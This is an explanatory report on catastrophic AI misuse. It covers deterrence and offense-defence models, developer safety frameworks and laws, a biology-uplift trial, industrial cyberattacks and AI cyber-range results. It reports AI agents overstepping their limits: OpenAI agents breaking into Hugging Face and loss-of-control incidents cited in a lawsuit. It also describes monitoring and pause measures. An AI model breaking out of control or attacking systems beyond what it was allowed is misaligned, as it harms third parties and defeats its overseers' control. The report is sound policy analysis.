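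They believe the situation already exists because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still wreck it. To keep the balance steady, they recommend agreeing not to fortify data centres, building them far from cities, making clear which attacks are more serious than others, and using inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. They do not expect the threat of sabotage to restrain terrorists, so they would deny them advanced chips and dangerous models instead.

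The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A government retaliating for a nuclear attack is responding to an event nobody could miss, whereas one sabotaging an AI project has to judge beforehand that the project is about to become dangerous. It could act too early and attack a rival that was only running a large computer, or act so late that the system may already be able to protect itself. Satellite images can reveal data centres but not a better algorithm, which might let a smaller and less conspicuous project succeed.

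Two parts of the proposal also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they count it as an advantage of covert attacks that a failed training run can look like an ordinary bug. If the victim mistakes an attack for a bug, the attack delays the project but deters nobody. If the victim recognises the attack, it may retaliate, and the states concerned have nuclear weapons. The effects of sabotage are also temporary, since engineers can restore copies of their software and replace damaged machines. By the calculation above, the less a state expects to lose by sabotage, the lower the level of suspicion at which acting first seems worthwhile.

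Still, the threat can have some effect without working perfectly. A government that expected to lose half of a very expensive project might prefer to negotiate. The authors describe the standoff as temporary, and states would have a reason to accept inspections while it lasted. Sabotage is more convincing as a way to buy time for an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### Whether defence can catch up

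Both the many-actors formula and the first-strike calculation leave out defences that improve along with the weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attacker and defender both invest more, the growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They compare the defender's task to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because the attacker can go round it, so completing the wall far more than doubles its value. France had not extended the fortifications of the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium.

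Their clearest model concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find *x* of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. For each flaw the attacker finds, the chance that the defender has missed it is 1 − *x*/10, so the attacker can expect *x*(1 − *x*/10) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
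|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

If AI improved both sides' searches equally, attackers would gain until each side could find half the flaws, and defenders would gain after that. This pattern arises when a well-defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can find gaps before then, and the attacker only has to get through somewhere. In missile defence, the defender probably can't ever cover every point. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave two getting through on average, and a hundred against a hundred leave 20. Swarms of drones might favour either side, because defending drones can hover and fight several attackers in turn.

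Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and in attacks on critical infrastructure. The software that runs power grids and waterworks often goes unrepaired for years, because operators cannot switch the equipment off or the original supplier no longer exists. This breaks Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition, since finding a flaw does not mean it gets fixed. If defenders repaired only half the flaws they found, the attacker's expected number in the example would become *x*(1 − *x*/20). It would keep rising until it reached five, so better searching would never favour the defender. For such systems, repairing flaws quickly matters more than searching for them intelligently.

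Defenders can cover the whole threat from large asteroids, because there are only so many of them and astronomers can track each one. This approach doesn't work for inventions in general, because nobody can guard every point of attack without knowing what the attacks might be.

A shift in advantage from attack to defence could itself be dangerous. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate one, because deterrence then requires heavy spending on arms. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. That last result probably would not hold for weapons that devastate civilisation in a single use, because even a quick war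 could cause that devastation.

### Surveillance, world government and the power to misuse them

If ten million people could destroy a city and no defence worked, someone would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do it. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would monitor the recordings, and officers would look into anything suspicious. It would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A strong global authority would make sure every country took part, and would also forbid states to strike first.

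Such a system would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and the software catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among 8.2 billion people, it would flag 8,200 plotters and about 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

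The more serious objection is that whoever ran this system would hold more power than any government in history, and might misuse that power or any weapon they had taken from others. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion, and that if a vicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether surveillance and world government would be good overall. Hanson thinks this leaves the argument lopsided, and writes that if it is worth searching for new benefits of stronger government, it is also worth searching for new harms.

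Ćirković adds that repression could create the very people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional character is no evidence of how common such people are, but Ćirković is right that the apocalyptic residual need not have a fixed size. If surveillance stopped nine attacks out of ten but made ten times as many people want to attack, it would not reduce the number of successful attacks.

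Concentrating a dangerous power in one government reduces *N* in the formula to one, which helps only if that government is very unlikely to misuse the power. A thousand actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in any year, together produce a 9.5 per cent risk over a century, while a single ruler with a yearly chance of 1 per cent produces a 63 per cent risk. No rival would be left to deter or stop that ruler.

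Bostrom would divide control of the system among several independent bodies, which would have to agree before anyone could use it. The system would reveal only the information needed for a particular decision. A government could also build it and leave it mostly switched off until a danger appeared. He argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic, since a suitable system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. But a system built in advance would also be available to the next government, and divided control works only while the bodies that share it remain independent.

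He also recommends starting with more modest measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own DNA synthesis machines. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could also check the backgrounds of their staff. These steps would concentrate far less power than a panopticon, but they would protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified.

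## How AI developers and laws define catastrophic misuse

Companies that build advanced AI have to choose which dangers to guard against before they have harmed anyone. OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists a few dangers and sets capability thresholds for them. Anthropic calls these if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has a dangerous ability, the company should add stricter safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that cover much the same dangers. None of these policies or rules lists weather control or molecular machines.

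### From a threat to a threshold

A developer begins a threat model by naming an actor and a harm, such as a small group that wants to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb. It then lists what the group would have to do and looks for the step that is hardest today. The hardest step for this group is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a model could not supply even if it explained bomb design perfectly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. Developers are more concerned about these weapons because an AI model might provide that expertise.

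A model can raise an attack's chance of success most by helping with the hardest step. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, which a group would complete with chances of 50, 20, 2 and 50 per cent. The whole attempt then has a 0.1 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5). A model that made the first step certain would only double this, while one that raised the third step from 2 to 6 per cent would triple it. Making the third step certain would raise the total to 5 per cent, and the 20 per cent step would become the main obstacle.

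The developer then tests whether its model makes the hardest step easier. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, equipped with the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and sometimes adds slower studies by outside experts or in laboratories. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. But most automated tests measure a substitute for the real ability. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little help to a beginner doing the work, and only a laboratory trial can measure that help.

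Finally, the developer sets a capability threshold and attaches safeguards to it. OpenAI considers guarding against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted users. The developer also has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could remove the refusals and would escape the monitoring.

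### A worked example of marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. If *A* is the number of attempts a year, *p*₀ the chance of success without the model, *p*₁ the chance with it and *D* the number of deaths per success, then:

extra deaths a year = *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt some kind of attack, the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and each success kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

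The 200 deaths are an average, and in most years nobody would die. The model raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from about 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. It lowers the chance of ten years with no successful attack from 90 per cent to 74 per cent, so the difference would be hard to detect from a decade of experience.

The table changes one guess at a time and keeps the others as they were.

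| Guess | Low value | Extra deaths a year | High value | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.11% | 10 | 1% | 900 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 2 | 1 million | 20,000 |

The model adds one death in a hundred years if all three values are low, and 900,000 deaths a year if all three are high. Tests of the model can narrow only the second guess, and only partly. They can't show how many groups will try, and a model that makes success more likely may also encourage more groups to try. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing safeguards, because some of the unknowns cancel out. A safeguard that denied help to nine groups out of ten would prevent 90 per cent of the extra deaths, whether that meant 180 deaths or 18,000.

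The answer also depends on what the developer means by "without the model". OpenAI's baseline for help with known biological and chemical threats is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for help with new weapons is the best AI models of 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small steps from looking harmless. If five successive models each raised the chance of success by 0.04 percentage points, each would add only 40 expected deaths a year compared with the previous one, but together they would add 200.

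All three companies nevertheless make some allowance for their competitors. If a rival's model without safeguards had already raised the chance of success to 0.25 per cent, a new model that raised it to 0.3 per cent would add 50 expected deaths, not 200. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google may consider other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the risk competitors already pose.

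The argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. If two companies offered equally capable models without safeguards, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would save nobody, even though withdrawing both would save 200 people a year.

### The three company policies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
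| Misuse thresholds | Biological and chemical; cyber | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation |
| Lower threshold for weapons | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | Help for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant harm |
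| Higher threshold for weapons | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the technical work without people | Replaces the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Help for the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

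OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A High capability makes existing kinds of attack significantly more dangerous, so OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must halt further development. In cybersecurity, a model at the High level might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At the Critical level, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

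Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises that in some circumstances it will delay a model capable enough to automate AI research, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe.

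The lists of dangers differ, too. Anthropic's has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and because it thought much of the remedy lay with society. Five months later, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes this as the power to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI and Google were considering much the same ability, so their lists partly reflect each company's choice of what to include.

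### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

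- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 people in its RAISE Act. Amendments in March 2026 aligned the definition with California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The thresholds in both laws determine which risks a developer has to assess, so the duty applies before anyone has died.

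The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify. Developers are also asked to look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and society.

These definitions vary enormously in scale. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that definitions vary and offers one as an example.

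| Definition | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| METR's example | Thousands killed | Billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, for new weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
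| Bostrom's devastation of civilisation | At least 15% of humanity killed, now about 1.2 billion | World output more than halved for over a decade |

The number of deaths in Bostrom's definition is more than 20 million times California's minimum. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 50 people but injured thousands. If an AI model had given the cult expert-level help with the poison, the attack could have counted as catastrophic under California's definition, provided enough of the injuries were serious, but it would have fallen far short of Bostrom's. Anthropic's own policy does not use the legal definition. It uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

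A low number makes sense for a law about reporting and precautions, since a government would want to learn of a weakness before millions were at risk. The list of causes is more limiting when the danger is physical control. Suppose someone used an AI model to steer a hurricane into a city, killing a thousand people. A hurricane is not one of the listed weapons, so the deaths would count under the American definition only if the model had acted without meaningful oversight or escaped control. The European code is more flexible because it also requires developers to consider risks outside its list.

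### Why the lists leave out weather and molecular machines

OpenAI has published the five criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track. In the fuller wording of the framework, a risk must be:

- *plausible*, with an identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm;
- *measurable*, so that tests can closely follow the relevant ability;
- *severe*, by OpenAI's definition of severe harm;
- *net new*, in that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using tools from about 2021;
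- *instantaneous or irremediable*, so that people suffer the harm at once or can no longer prevent it.

Biological misuse meets these criteria fairly well. Expertise is a large part of the difficulty of an attack, experts can write tests for that expertise, and a disease may spread before anyone can respond. Cyberattack skills are even easier to test, because a developer can ask the model to break into real software in an isolated environment. A cyberattacker also needs no factory or laboratory, since the model can act directly on computers.

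OpenAI's framework does not assess weather control, and its criteria suggest why. The harm from a steered hurricane would be severe, new and immediate, but it is much harder to identify how a present-day model would help someone steer one. The capability would also be hard to measure, because a model could do well with simulated storms and fail with real ones.

Molecular machines fail for similar reasons. An escaped replicator could do irreversible harm, and a developer could test whether a model predicts the outcome of single reactions. But nobody has shown how to go from placing a few carbon atoms precisely to building a factory, so a developer would not know which ability to test for as a warning sign. An attacker attempting RAND's extinction scenario with greenhouse gases would mainly lack industrial capacity, which a model cannot supply by giving advice. Nor can advice supply the space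 programme an attacker would need to move a large asteroid.

These criteria favour dangers that a company can study now. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research, even though a nuclear weapon could clearly kill thousands of people. It cited physical barriers, and explained that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting because much of the necessary information is secret. OpenAI therefore does not necessarily consider a danger harmless because it is missing from the main list.

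One of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to the dangers of physical control. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. A system that could invent a molecular factory would probably qualify. For now, Anthropic tests only whether AI can automate AI research, which it finds easier to measure and which could speed up all the other dangers. This test will give early warning if AI automates its own development before it masters the physical sciences, but it might not if a narrower system makes a breakthrough in chemistry first.

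### The decisions of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This was a serious loss of control rather than misuse, but the same skills would be useful to a criminal directing the agents.

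OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring raises a top-priority alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

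On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. According to OpenAI, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction at every stage.

In August 2026, some of Astra's training and testing went ahead under the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. This complied with the rule about halting development only if the new requirements met the Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did. In 2025, the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it was still promising to revise the framework, although it thought Astra might already have reached that level.

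OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It still wanted to sell cyber skills to defenders, and on 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model listed on its *Safety* page.

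Anthropic's main decision was that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for new ones. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace a world-leading specialist in designing a new one. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic had already judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons.

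For a model at the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, exemptions only for trusted users, and security against theft. At the higher threshold, it recommends that developers be able to withstand well-funded attackers with skilled staff. The higher threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks only a small number of people, perhaps hundreds, have the relevant expertise, and it cannot safely test a model by asking it to do the work.

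### Who checks the developers?

In each of these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided how dangerous it was. Staff who prepare an assessment know that a bad result would hurt their employer, and the policies give them a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the directions for preventing misuse reasonable but objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI itself decides what meets the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks.

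Outsiders can find it difficult to check even how the work is organised. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed.

The developers partly accept the criticism. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Until then, it will hire outsiders each year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It promises a full outside review of its reasoning only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a full review at other times.

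In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will have access to models, source code and training data, and will publish some of their findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement came soon after California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Outside evaluation improves on self-assessment, but the evaluators' first tasks mostly concern whether OpenAI's models behave as intended. An evaluator could confirm that a model obeys its operators without learning how much it would help someone poison people.

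### Moving thresholds

Developers can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Under its 2025 framework, the company may release a model with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Some safety experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concern.

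Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that could help with known weapons, need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it put that standard into effect for the first time. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the new wording refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which seems harder than helping a team that already has experts. A model might therefore have met the old threshold but not the new one, which Anthropic used to judge Opus 5.5.

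Anthropic replies that it has to correct thresholds that measure the wrong thing. It explained the exclusion of insiders by arguing that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that a few thieves among its staff would hardly affect this. It also publishes a record of each change on its policy page. This is a fair defence of revision in general, and some revisions have made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Google added a set of lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner. But outsiders cannot tell from a published explanation whether the company would have made the same change if its next model had been further from the threshold. They could judge this better if developers tested each new model against both the old and new wording for a time.

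### Dangers nobody has listed

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. This is close to Bostrom's worry about inventions nobody has thought of yet, because no one could have written a test for them.

Developers reply that their lists can grow. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and keeps the second list for research on dangers it cannot yet measure. Google continues to look for other areas of severe risk. Updating the lists should work for dangers that develop gradually, such as weather control, which would probably take years of simulations and field trials. It would work less well if a model made several discoveries between reviews.

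Another approach is to limit general ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits and prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

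Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about ten, and better models have lower scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

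Unlike a list of dangers, a limit of this kind could slow the arrival of dangers that nobody has named. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon, depending on their tools and how long they could reason. Developers would still need threat models to decide which requests to refuse, and governments would need them to decide which factories or laboratories to watch.

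## Tests of AI help with laboratory work and industrial equipment

Advice from an AI system can cause physical harm only if someone is able to follow it, but a system connected to machinery can give the commands itself. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology and whether AI models can attack simulated networks and real industrial equipment.

### A trial with 153 beginners

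*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of AI advice in a laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters.

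The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

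The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had expected AI to raise the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12 to 27 per cent.

### What nine successes can show

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance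 of detecting the effect.

Partial progress is more informative because more people achieved it. With AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without it. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an advantage at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

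The researchers combined the results from the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of beginners would succeed at such a task without AI, about 28 per cent would succeed with it, but the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent. They added this analysis afterwards, which makes it less trustworthy than a planned one, although other versions of the model produced similar results.

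It is hard to base a decision on an interval this wide. In the earlier invented example, ten groups a year would cause 100 expected deaths without AI. An uplift of 1.42 would add 42 expected deaths, but the low end of the interval would mean 26 fewer and the high end 162 more. The uplift for a whole attack could also differ from the uplift for one laboratory task.

Much of the clearest help was with growing cells, which more than half the participants could do without AI. If success at each task were independent, even perfect help with growing cells would have multiplied the overall success rate by only about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.553). Far fewer participants assembled the right DNA, and the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for that task.

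The trial left out some obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, study at home and ask other people for help, which the rules prevented participants from doing. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

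The models in the trial are also out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were available only in its last weeks. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 5.5, a much later model, could significantly help people with basic training. No comparable public trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### Why written tests gave a different picture

AI models had already outscored experts on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. Most participants in the trial failed even though they could use o3.

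A written test of this kind measures how well a model answers questions from a specialist, who knows which details matter and describes them in technical language. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some skills, such as recognising healthy cells by eye, are hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a better way of showing people what to do might help beginners even without any improvement in the model's knowledge. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

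The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Better training in using the models might have made them more helpful, but people who used them more did no better than the others at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to compare.

### Attacks that reached machinery

Industrial equipment is already built and running, so an attacker only needs to take control of it. Human hackers have several times gained the kind of physical control that RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to cause human extinction, but the damage has been limited.

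The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which reportedly spent years on it and tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Even so, Iran soon replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium.

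On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and switching equipment back on by hand, but some control systems took months to repair. A more automated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

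The attacks of July 2026 hit many more sites. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports disruption at water and wastewater plants in at least seven American states, with loss of pressure and flooding. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, the US cybersecurity agency counted more than 100 targets that month. Officials suspected Iran but had not established who was responsible.

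Workers in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, took manual control of a pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). In the same month, an attack shut down a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply.

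None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe, partly because people could take over from the computers. That defence would weaken if thousands of plants failed at once, or if an attack destroyed equipment that takes months to replace. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the July attackers targeted about one in 1,500. Stuxnet took years to prepare for a single plant. The July attackers took advantage of many utilities using the same controllers, and AI could help them attack more utilities by reducing the work each new target requires.

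Nobody has publicly attributed the July attacks to AI. At a meeting in July 2025, about 50 experts broadly agreed that AI had so far changed attackers' methods only gradually, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They said criminals had little reason to change because they made plenty of money with stolen passwords and well-known software flaws. Some attackers have since tried AI on industrial targets. In January 2026, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to look for a way into the controls of a Mexican water utility, but failed to reach them.

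### Simulated attacks on office and industrial networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how far models can get by themselves in attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An attack on one range, The Last Ones, which represents a company's office network, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, and an attack on it takes seven steps. Neither range has active defenders, and the models start with access to the network.

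| Range | Type of network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Office, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Office, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Office, undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
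| Cooling Tower | Industrial, undefended | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Office, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
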